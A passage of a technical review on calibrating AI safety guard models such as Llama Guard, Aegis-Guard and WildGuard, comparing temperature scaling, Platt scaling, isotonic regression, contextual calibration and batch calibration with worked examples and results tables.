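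Aegis-Guard is a better test, because NVIDIA made it by fine-tuning the first Llama Guard on safety labels. *AEGIS* (2024) used LoRA and 11,000 examples, and replaced Meta's categories with its own. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the average F1 score on public prompt datasets rose from 74.4 to 80.0 for both the Permissive and Defensive versions. On XSTest responses, the F1 score fell from 82.0 to 60.4 for the Permissive version and 52.8 for the Defensive one.

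Calibration also improved on some datasets and got worse on others. Liu and colleagues found that both Aegis versions had a much lower ECE than Llama Guard 1's 28.6 on the WildGuardMix prompts, but a higher ECE than its 9.0 on the OpenAI dataset. Some of these changes must come from NVIDIA's different policy rather than from damage to the model, since the public datasets follow neither company's rules exactly. No one seems to have fine-tuned a guard on safety labels under an unchanged policy and published which of its earlier decisions changed.

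## How does temperature scaling work, and how many labels does it need?

Temperature scaling divides a guard's log-odds by a single number, the temperature T. The operator chooses T by comparing the guard's scores with the correct labels on a set of examples. Guo and colleagues made the method popular in 2017, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox, who used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

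### Fitting the temperature

The general formula divides every logit by T before the softmax. With two labels, it simplifies to

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ / T))

where ℓ is the log-odds, z_unsafe − z_safe. Log-odds of 4 give a confidence of 0.98 at T = 1 (no correction), 0.88 at T = 2 and 0.73 at T = 4. At T = 0.5 it rises to 0.9997.

Temperature scaling also works on a hosted guard that returns probabilities instead of logits, unless the service rounds the probabilities to 0 or 1. The operator can compute the log-odds from the probability. For example, a p(unsafe) of 0.98 implies log-odds of ln(0.98 / 0.02), or 3.9. Mattei and Loureiro also show that scaling the log-probabilities gives the same result as scaling the logits.

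To fit T, the operator minimizes the average negative log-likelihood of the correct labels. Suppose a guard makes 100 predictions, all with log-odds of 4 or −4, and 88 are right. The average loss is 0.50 at T = 1, 0.37 at T = 2 and 0.43 at T = 4. It is higher at T = 1 because the guard is too confident in its 12 wrong predictions, and at T = 4 because it is not confident enough in the 88 right ones. The minimum is at T = 4 / ln(88 / 12), or 2.01, where the confidence equals the accuracy of 0.88.

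Real log-odds vary between inputs, so one temperature usually can't match confidence to accuracy at every level. Setting the slope of the penalty to zero gives the condition that the best temperature meets:

Σ |ℓ_i| × (c_i − r_i) = 0

Here c_i is the confidence in prediction i after scaling, and r_i is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others, and predictions with extreme log-odds count for more. Some ECE can therefore remain even on the examples used for fitting.

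The temperature is easy to compute. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the penalty is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search cannot get stuck at a wrong value. Guo and colleagues needed ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

The fit fails if the guard makes no mistakes on the labelled examples. Raising the confidence then always lowers the penalty, so the best temperature falls towards zero and every confidence goes to 1. A guard that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 examples, and an 8% chance on 50. As one remedy, Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, but that would stop temperature scaling from correcting an underconfident guard. WildGuard seems to have been underconfident on jailbreak prompts.

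### What temperature scaling cannot change

Temperature scaling doesn't change any predicted label at the 0.5 threshold, so the false alarms and misses stay the same. With two labels, it also preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence, because confidence depends only on how far the log-odds are from zero, and temperature scaling divides all those distances by the same number, T.

With three labels, as in Qwen3Guard, temperature scaling still cannot change the most likely label, but it can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and another has 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The first has the higher confidence, but at T = 2 its confidence falls to 0.42 and the second's falls to 0.47. The first would then go to a reviewer before the second.

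### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ℓ + b)))

Platt scaling multiplies the guard's log-odds of "unsafe" by a and adds b. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The offset b moves every input towards the same label, which can correct a guard that leans towards "safe". Suppose a guard gives log-odds of 4 and −4 equally often, and its "unsafe" labels are right 95% of the time but its "safe" labels only 75%. Temperature scaling gives both labels a confidence of 0.85. The ECE is then zero, but 25% of the inputs with a p(unsafe) of 0.15 are unsafe. Platt scaling, with a = 0.51 and b = 0.92, gives the correct probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25.

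The offset can also change decisions. If the same guard assigns log-odds of −1 to a new input, p(unsafe) is 0.27 and the label is "safe". Platt scaling raises the probability to 0.60, so the label becomes "unsafe". The operator then has to check false alarms and misses again, as after retraining. The offset depends on the share of unsafe examples in the fitting set, and it will be wrong if that share is different in real traffic.

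Platt scaling's offset helps most when a model is often wrong despite high confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models that state their confidence as part of the answer. On one set of science questions, Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 68.7 points, which temperature scaling lowered to 26.2 and Platt scaling to 3.0. Temperature scaling fell short because the model's accuracy was near chance, and no temperature can push a high confidence below one half.

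For other models, the offset does not improve calibration. Guo and colleagues tested a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and temperature scaling cut its ECE from 6.6 to 1.8 points. Matrix scaling, which is equivalent to Platt scaling when there are two labels, gave the same result.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the guard's score rises, without assuming a formula. Suppose six examples have p(unsafe) values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the third, fifth and sixth are unsafe. The method starts with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 as its estimates. The fourth estimate is lower than the third despite its higher score, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5. The final estimates are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

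Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but it easily overfits small samples. In the example, every input that scores 0.8 or more gets a corrected probability of exactly 1, based on two examples. It also gives many inputs the same score, so an operator can't tell which of them are the least certain. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5 on average.

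Isotonic regression usually needs the most labels because it fits a separate value for each step of its curve, while temperature scaling fits one number and Platt scaling fits two. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which corrects the scores of Laya, a model that is not a guard, describes a simpler method that averages within bins and requires at least ten examples in each. Isotonic regression has no such minimum, so a step can rest on very few labels. Liu and colleagues didn't try Platt scaling or isotonic regression on guards, although the offset in Platt scaling might suit the Llama Guards, which are mainly overconfident when they predict "safe".

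### Does it matter where the labels come from?

Liu and colleagues had no separate validation set for most of their datasets, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest's 450 prompts and applied that temperature to all the other datasets.

This borrowed temperature did little for prompt classification. The average ECE over the seven prompt datasets fell for four of the six guards, by 2.2 points for Llama Guard 1 and by less than 1 point for the other three. But that average includes XSTest, the dataset used to fit the temperature, where Llama Guard 1's ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4. A gain there doesn't show how well the temperature works on new data. Without XSTest, the average fell by less than a point for three guards and rose for the other three, according to a recalculation from the paper's figures. Across all six guards, it stayed at about 22 points.

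The borrowed temperature improved calibration more for response classification, where the average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards. The exception was MD-Judge, whose ECE rose on all four response datasets, from an average of 11.4 to 14.5. MD-Judge was not overconfident before scaling, so it had little to gain from lower confidence. Much of the improvement for the Llama Guards came from one dataset, the HarmBench responses, where Llama Guard 2's ECE fell from 24.9 to 14.1.

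To test labels from the same dataset as the test examples, Liu and colleagues fitted new temperatures for the three Llama Guards on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set. The table shows each model's ECE on the WildGuardMix test set, in percentage points.

| Guard | Task | No correction | 450 XSTest prompts | 100 WildGuardMix examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
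| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard 1 | Responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The 100 matching examples worked better than the 450 borrowed ones in every case. For responses, the XSTest temperature left Llama Guard 2 and 3 worse calibrated than they were without correction. These results come from only one sample of 100 examples and three related guards.

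Even with matching examples, the ECE on prompts stayed above 16 points. The match was not perfect, because GPT-4 labelled most of WildGuardMix's training set and people labelled its test set. A single temperature may also be too simple a correction. On XSTest, four of the six guards still had an ECE above 11 points, even though the fitting and test data were identical. These guards may have a bias towards one label, which only an offset can remove. The researchers also searched only for temperatures up to 5, which may have been too low.

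A temperature fitted on a different kind of data can do more damage than this. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on multiple-choice questions, with one temperature fitted on similar questions and another on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions. For a version of Llama 3.1, the temperature from similar questions was 2.18 and cut the ECE from 17.8 to 2.2 points. The Alpaca temperature was 0.53, which made an overconfident model more confident and raised its ECE to 25.1. The Alpaca temperature also worsened calibration for Vicuna but improved it for OLMo 2 and Mistral.

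The borrowed questions may have been too easy. Jin and colleagues mention that multiple-choice questions made from Alpaca had wrong answers that were trivial to rule out. If they used these questions to fit the temperature, the model would have made few mistakes, and the best temperature would have been low. A guard operator could make the same error by fitting a temperature on obviously harmful and obviously harmless prompts.

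### The Safety-Flag benchmark

The largest improvements from temperature scaling in content moderation come from Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark of July 2026, but they are for general-purpose models rather than guard models. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, which cover harmful prompts and responses, jailbreaks, toxic dialogue, statements about social groups, harmless prompts that look unsafe, and immoral actions.

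Each model chose between option A, which flags the item, and option B, which does not. Hu calculated the confidence from the logits of the two option letters, much as for a guard. The labels come from the original datasets, and a fixed rule converts them to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items. Their agreement with the converted labels was 0.89 and 0.87 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest on the Aegis items, at 0.68 and 0.61.

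Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items (about 700) and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 such splits. The last two columns show the model's error rate on all items, and its error rate on the half with the highest confidence when people review the rest.

| Model | T | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, no review | Errors, half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
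| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9 | 3.7 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4 | 5.1 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Every model was overconfident, and temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Five of the six temperatures were above 5, outside the range Liu and colleagues tried for guard models. Llama-3.1-8B remained the worst calibrated. It also still flagged 85% of harmless items, because temperature scaling can't change a model's decisions.

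The two halves came from the same seven datasets and had the same share of harmful items, so the results show how well temperature scaling works when the labelled examples match the traffic. Hu did not test whether a temperature fitted on some of the datasets works on the others.

Human review of a fixed share of items helped exactly as much after scaling as before, because the same items had the lowest confidence. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs before scaling but gained least from review, because its confidence was worst at separating right decisions from wrong ones. If reviewers instead see every item below a fixed confidence, raising the temperature gives them more items to review. At T = 2, for example, a cut-off of 0.55 includes every item with an original confidence below about 0.60.

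The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings had a lower ECE than the uncorrected token probabilities for all six models. After temperature scaling, the token probabilities were better calibrated for every model except OLMo-2-7B. They were also better for choosing which items to review.

Hu compared the general-purpose models with four guards on six of the datasets, leaving out immoral actions because the guards' policies don't cover them. The general-purpose models had an average ECE of 20.5 points. All four guards were better calibrated, with an ECE of 7.6 for Aegis-Guard, 9.2 for WildGuard, 15.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for ShieldGemma. Aegis-Guard and WildGuard had an advantage on the two datasets that overlap with their training data. The guards also had fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, whose policy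 covers only four types of harm, missed 50%. The general-purpose models missed 18% on average.

Hu fitted temperatures only for the general-purpose models, so the large reductions in ECE may not carry over to the guards. Guards that start with a lower ECE have less to gain. If much of the guards' error comes from a bias towards "safe", temperature scaling will also remove less of it.

The wording of the instruction matters too. Hu swapped the letters of the two options for four models on three datasets. In four of the twelve combinations, the model's main type of error switched between false alarms and misses. On the immoral-actions dataset, the swap cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate from 100% to 42%. An operator who edits a guard's instruction should therefore fit the temperature again, even if the traffic has not changed.

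### How many labels are enough?

A small labelled sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, and therefore of the temperature T. If a guard is right on 85 of 100 labelled examples, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. If all the log-odds are 4 or −4, the best estimate of T is 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 3.2. With 1,000 examples and the same accuracy, the range narrows to 2.1 to 2.5.

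A rough temperature removes much of the error. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) fitted temperatures for an image classifier on samples of different sizes. The average ECE was 2.4 points with 250 labels and 1.1 with 5,000, and going from 2,500 to 5,000 made almost no difference. For guards, the only direct evidence is the 100 WildGuardMix examples. About a hundred matching labels therefore seem enough to start with, and several hundred would make the temperature much more stable. In Hu's test, which used about 700 labels, the temperature's standard deviation across splits was 0.2 to 0.4 for five of the models and 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

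Checking the calibration takes more labels than fitting the temperature. The check needs separate examples, and ECE divides them into bins. If 100 test examples fall evenly into ten bins, the standard error of the accuracy in each bin is about 11 points, which can easily hide a remaining gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy.

The number of unsafe examples matters as well as the total. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains one unsafe message on average, too few to estimate how often the guard misses them. Labelling extra high-scoring messages would help, but the sample would no longer match the traffic, so the operator would have to give those messages less weight in the fit.

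### Wrong labels and disagreement

Labelling mistakes also distort the temperature. Suppose a guard outputs log-odds of 4 or −4 and is right 95% of the time, so the correct temperature is 1.4. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the guard appears to be right only 86% of the time, and the fitted temperature rises to 2.2, which makes the guard underconfident.

Majority votes can have the opposite effect, because they hide disagreement between annotators. Suppose that on every example, seven out of ten annotators agree with the guard. The guard then matches every majority vote, so fitting pushes T towards zero. If the operator counts each annotator's label separately, the guard is right 70% of the time, and the fitted T is 4.7.

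*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured this effect on photographs of everyday objects and animals, with about 51 human labels each, and on sentence pairs, with 100 human judgements each of whether one sentence follows from the other. For three models of different sizes on each task, Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary single labels and another on the full spread of human labels. The temperature fitted on the full spread was always higher, by a factor of about 1.3 for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 for sentence pairs. Using the single-label temperature instead raised the Brier score by at most 0.003 for photographs, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. Isotonic regression fitted on single labels had the same problem.

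These factors probably overstate the effect of disagreement. Dogah fitted the second temperature on half of the test dataset but the first on separate validation data, so the first was partly a borrowed temperature. The items in the sentence dataset are also unusually ambiguous, and the models got only 50% to 53% of one of its two parts right. Dogah did not test guards, but judging whether a message is unsafe seems closer to interpreting a sentence than to recognizing a cat.

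Dogah recommends collecting several labels per example and fitting the temperature to all of them. A prompt that seven out of ten annotators call unsafe then counts as 0.7 unsafe and 0.3 safe. These proportions are the right target if the operator wants the guard's score to predict how a randomly chosen reviewer would decide. If a policy team makes the final decision, some of the disagreement is annotator error, and fitting the temperature to it would make the guard less confident than it should be. The operator would then do better to have the policy team label the examples.

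## Can a guard model be corrected with no data at all?

Contextual calibration uses a guard's output on a blank input to correct its scores, so it needs no labels or traffic. Liu and colleagues tested this on guard models, apparently for the first time, and concluded that it works well for classifying prompts, particularly when there are no labels for fitting a temperature. Their figures support that conclusion for only two of the six guards that classify prompts.

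### How the correction works

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed the method for GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model. They turned GPT-3 into a classifier by putting a few labelled examples in its prompt. After two labelled film reviews, they entered "N/A" in place of a third review, and GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Since "N/A" expresses no opinion, they considered 50% the ideal probability. They traced the bias to GPT-3 giving higher probability to labels that are frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text.

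To correct a real prediction, the operator divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive". Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", which rescale to 48% and 52%. The label changes to "Negative" because the review's 60% for "Positive" is lower than the 61.8% that "N/A" got.

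On the log-odds scale, the division becomes a subtraction:

corrected log-odds = ℓ − ℓ_blank

Here ℓ is the log-odds of "unsafe" for a real input and ℓ_blank is the log-odds for the blank one. This is Platt scaling with a fixed at 1 and b set to −ℓ_blank, so the operator gets the offset by running the guard once on the blank input and needs no labels. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this and several related corrections as different choices of reference point for the decision. In contextual calibration, the reference point is the blank input's own score, so the corrected guard labels a prompt "unsafe" whenever its original p(unsafe) for that prompt is higher than its p(unsafe) for a space.

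Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration can therefore change decisions, but it can't make a guard less confident in both labels at once. If a guard gives log-odds of 4 or −4 for "unsafe" and is right 88% of the time, adding 1 changes the log-odds to 5 and −3. Confidence in "unsafe" rises from 0.98 to 0.99 and confidence in "safe" falls only to 0.95, so both remain too high.

Zhao and colleagues note that they wanted more correct labels, not a closer match between confidence and accuracy. On news articles sorted by topic, the largest GPT-3's accuracy without examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. Their formula applies a softmax to the divided probabilities instead of simply rescaling them to sum to 1. This choice affects ECE, but it made no difference to their results because they used only the top label. For a guard that gives a blank input exactly 50%, simple rescaling leaves every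 score unchanged, but the softmax limits confidence to 88%. Liu and colleagues probably used simple rescaling, since the correction hardly changed the ECE of Aegis-Guard Permissive, whose score for a single space is close to 50%.

### What guards output for a blank input

Liu and colleagues gave each guard a single space as the prompt. For response classification, they used a space for both the prompt and the response. The table shows the probability of "safe" for this blank input and the factor by which the correction would multiply the odds of "unsafe", which is p(safe) divided by p(unsafe).

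| Guard | "Safe", blank prompt | Multiplier | "Safe", blank prompt and response | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 199 | 77.7% | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 90 | 99.2% | 124 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 9.5 | 98.8% | 82 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 75.5% | 3.1 | 73.1% | 2.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 1.1 | 53.1% | 1.1 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 0.4 | 29.4% | 0.4 |
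| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 98.8% | 82 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 91.7% | 11 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 89.3% | 8.3 |

The correction is drastic for a guard that gives a space a probability of being safe close to 100%. Suppose Llama Guard 2 gives a prompt a 98% probability of being safe. The odds of "unsafe" are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204, and multiplying them by 90 gives 1.84. The corrected p(unsafe) is 1.84 / 2.84 = 0.65, so the guard blocks the prompt. It also blocks any other prompt with an original p(unsafe) above 1.1%. For WildGuard the cut-off falls to 0.5%. For Aegis-Guard Defensive, which gives a space a higher probability of being unsafe than safe, it rises to about 71%.

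Scores this close to certainty also make the multiplier unstable. If WildGuard's score for a space were 99.8% instead of 99.5%, the multiplier would be 499 instead of 199.

### Results on prompts

Average ECE over the seven prompt datasets fell for five of the six guards and rose for WildGuard. But two of those datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so a guard scores better on them by favouring "unsafe", and the correction shifts every guard except Aegis-Guard Defensive in that direction. The last two columns exclude those two datasets and are recalculated from Liu and colleagues' figures.

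| Guard | Seven datasets, before | After | Five with both labels, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

On the five datasets that contain both safe and unsafe prompts, only Llama Guard 1 and Aegis-Guard Defensive clearly improve. The Defensive version improves more than the original average suggested, because that average included two datasets where every prompt is unsafe, and the correction raised the guard's ECE there by making it less likely to label prompts unsafe. The correction had the opposite effect on WildGuard, whose ECE fell to 0.2 and 0.1 on those two datasets but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 on the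 OpenAI dataset. A guard that labelled every prompt in the OpenAI dataset unsafe with full confidence would have an ECE of 69, so the corrected WildGuard was not far from doing that.

The comparison with temperature scaling also changes when XSTest is excluded. Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration better for prompts, but their temperature was fitted on XSTest, which gave it an unfair advantage on that dataset. On the four remaining datasets with both safe and unsafe labels, contextual calibration has the lower average ECE for Llama Guard 1 and both Aegis guards, and temperature scaling has the lower one for Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

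The share of unsafe prompts seems to explain much of the variation between datasets. Llama Guard 3 improved on the three datasets where 44% to 65% of prompts are unsafe, but got worse on the OpenAI dataset (31%) and ToxicChat (13%). Llama Guard 2's ECE fell from 34.7 to 18.8 on the Aegis test set but rose from 13.7 to 39.4 on the OpenAI dataset. Both guards miss many unsafe prompts, so pushing them towards "unsafe" corrects mistakes, but it also creates false alarms, which outweigh the corrections when most prompts are harmless. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless should expect results closer to those on ToxicChat.

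On jailbreak prompts, the correction lowered the six guards' average ECE from 50.8 to 43.9, while the borrowed temperature lowered it only to 49.1. But presumably nearly all these prompts are unsafe too. Aegis-Guard Defensive is the only guard that the correction moves towards "safe", and its ECE rose from 40.4 to 54.5.

Liu and colleagues report only ECE for the corrected guards. An operator would also need to know how many labels changed and how many of those changes were new false alarms.

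### Why it fails on responses

For responses, average ECE rose for seven of the nine guards. MD-Judge, the best calibrated before correction, went from 11.4 to 33.3, and HarmBench-Llama went from 28.0 to 38.4. All five guards with multipliers above 8 got worse by at least 6.6 points. Of the other four, Llama Guard 1 and Aegis-Guard Defensive improved to 19.1 and 19.0, while WildGuard and Aegis-Guard Permissive got worse by 2 points or less.

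One explanation is that blank inputs work poorly when the classifier has to compare two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Batch Calibration*, on a task where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", the model favoured "yes", apparently because the two texts matched. The input meant to be neutral therefore had a correct answer, and using it to correct the model added a new bias.

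Liu and colleagues also showed how this affects guards by taking 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix and replacing every response with a space. If the guards judged only the response, the two groups would have scored the same.

| Guard | "Safe" after a safe prompt | "Safe" after an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

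The guards' scores for a blank response still depended on the prompt, so the operator cannot subtract the same bias everywhere. With both texts blank, Llama Guard 2's score of 99.2% gives a multiplier of 124. With only the response blank, its average score after a safe prompt would give a multiplier of only 1.7, and its average after an unsafe prompt would give 0.27, which would move scores towards "safe". The correction therefore removes a strong lean towards "safe" that largely disappears once a real prompt is present. These multipliers differ much less for Llama Guard 1, the only one of the three guards whose average ECE on responses fell.

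An operator could instead calculate a separate correction for each conversation by running the guard on the real prompt with a blank response. This would double the number of runs. It would also remove some useful information, because an unsafe prompt makes an unsafe response more likely. Liu and colleagues did not try this method.

*UniGuard* reports a better result on three benchmarks that are also more complex than single prompts. They contain conversations, records of AI agents' actions, or both, and two of them include a policy that the guard has to apply. The small UniGuard model had an average ECE of 15.3 with contextual calibration and 18.5 with a temperature fitted on examples held out from the training data. A version trained without a calibration loss had an ECE of 30.0, so contextual calibration may have halved the error.

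The exact improvement is uncertain because the corrected and uncorrected scores may come from different training runs. Temperature scaling can't change labels at the usual threshold, yet F1 on one benchmark was 64.7 with temperature scaling and 66.8 without correction. F1 scores after contextual calibration were within 0.3 points of those after temperature scaling on all three benchmarks, which suggests that few labels changed. The softmax version of the formula could lower ECE with so few label changes, because it limits confidence even when the blank input reveals no bias.

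### Choosing the blank input

Zhao and colleagues compared nine blank inputs for GPT-3 on film reviews and news topics. The table shows accuracy for some of them.

| Blank input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |

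Every blank input improved accuracy over the uncorrected model, but accuracy varied by about ten points depending on which input was used. "abc" did well on reviews and worst on news. Zhao and colleagues chose the average of three inputs because it scored highest on the news articles, but they needed labels to make that comparison. An operator without labels could average several blank inputs to reduce the risk of using a bad one, but could not check which was best.

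Liu and colleagues used only a space as the blank input for their ECE results. They also tried the word "unsafe" as a prompt, and Llama Guard 1's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%. That word has content, so it wouldn't be a sensible blank input, but the test shows how far one token can move a guard's score when there is no other text.

The standard choices can also be biased. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that correcting with "N/A" made GPT-J, an open language model, favour positive labels on film and product reviews, while correcting with random English words did not. Random texts also worked better when they were similar in length to the input. A space may therefore be a poor stand-in for a jailbreak prompt of several hundred words.

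### Random words from the domain

The subject of a text can bias a classifier as well. When Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random English words and asked whether they were hateful or neutral, it showed no preference. But it gave "hate" an average probability of 95% when the random words came from a dataset of tweets used to test hate detection. Only about half of the tweets in the dataset are hateful, and the random words formed no sentences, so GPT-J was apparently reacting to the vocabulary.

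Their method, domain-context calibration, treats this reaction as the bias to remove. The operator collects unlabelled texts from the domain and draws random words from them to make 20 random texts, each as long as an average text. The operator then runs the model on these texts, averages the probabilities for each label, divides later predictions by those averages, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If the average for "hate" is 95%, a tweet that scores 90% falls to 32%, because it scored lower than random words from the dataset.

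Fei and colleagues tested this on tweets labelled for hate, irony and offensive language. The table shows average F1 for two models.

| Model and examples in the prompt | No correction | "N/A" | Random words from the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

In the rows without examples, which are closest to how guards usually work, "N/A" lowered F1 by 25 and 15 points. Across 24 datasets, Fei and colleagues found the largest vocabulary bias in detection tasks such as these, which resemble content moderation more than film reviews do. They suggest that the bias may come partly from texts that only look hateful. XSTest contains such prompts.

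*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) reported less favourable results for both methods in a larger comparison, covering ten language models and 279 classification tasks. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) favour some labels even more. Random domain words helped most when the prompt contained few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Guards usually run without examples, where domain words helped most. However, neither study measured ECE or tested a guard model, so it is unknown whether domain words would improve a guard's calibration.

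The method also needs some data, though about 50 unlabelled texts were enough in Fei and colleagues' tests. An operator could collect that many soon after launch, or use a public dataset with a similar vocabulary before then. For a guard, words such as "bomb" and "poison" are evidence of harm as well as a source of false alarms. The more unsafe messages the sample contains, the more of these words the random texts will include, so the correction would make the guard more lenient when its traffic is more dangerous.

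### Is "safe" the right answer to a blank input?

Contextual calibration assumes that a model without bias would give every label the same probability on a blank input, such as "N/A" or a space. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) states this assumption. It is reasonable for film reviews, since "N/A" is neither praise nor criticism. It is not reasonable for a guard model, because a blank message contains nothing harmful and "safe" is therefore the correct label.

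Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated and gives a message containing only a space a 99% probability of being safe. The correction would multiply the guard's odds of "unsafe" by 99, so a prompt with a p(unsafe) of 0.02 would rise to 0.67. Only 2% of such prompts are unsafe, but the guard would block all of them. The correction does more damage when the guard gives the blank message a higher probability of being safe.

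Liu and colleagues write that a blank response "should logically be predicted" as safe, and they criticise the Llama Guards for changing this prediction when the prompt is unsafe. Yet their own correction for responses sets the score for a blank conversation to 50%.

The results are consistent with this objection. Aegis-Guard Defensive gives a space a 71% probability of being unsafe, which is clearly wrong, and its ECE improved most on both tasks once the two datasets with only unsafe prompts are left out. Llama Guard 1, which gives a space only a 75.5% probability of being safe, also improved on both. WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 give a blank prompt a probability of almost 100% of being safe, and both got worse on prompts. With so few guards, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a blank input could be used to check a guard for bias without correcting it. A guard that labels a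 space "unsafe" is probably biased towards that label, but a "safe" label may be correct.

An operator could also keep the method and change the target. Setting Llama Guard 2's score for a space to 10% unsafe instead of 50% would multiply the odds of unsafe by 10 instead of 90, and the prompt that was 98% safe would become 83% safe. But the blank input doesn't show whether 10% is a better target than 1% or 50%, so choosing between them requires evidence about real messages.

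Unlabelled messages can make a correction more accurate than one that uses no data. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) compared two corrections based on blank inputs with methods that use 600 unlabelled examples, on general text classification tasks. The methods with unlabelled examples consistently had a lower (better) negative log-likelihood.

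## What can unlabelled traffic tell us?

Unlabelled traffic shows how a guard scores real messages, but not how many of those scores are right. To correct the scores, an operator has to assume something about the messages. Batch calibration in effect assumes that about half of them are unsafe. Corrections for label shift assume that safe and unsafe messages each look the same as in an older labelled dataset, and that only the proportion of each has changed.

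### How batch calibration works

Zhou and colleagues developed batch calibration for general-purpose language models that classify text. The operator runs the model on a batch of unlabelled inputs and averages the probability of each label. The operator then corrects each prediction as in contextual calibration, but divides by these averages instead of the probabilities for a blank input. On the log-odds scale, this is again a subtraction:

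corrected log-odds = ℓ − ln(m / (1 − m))

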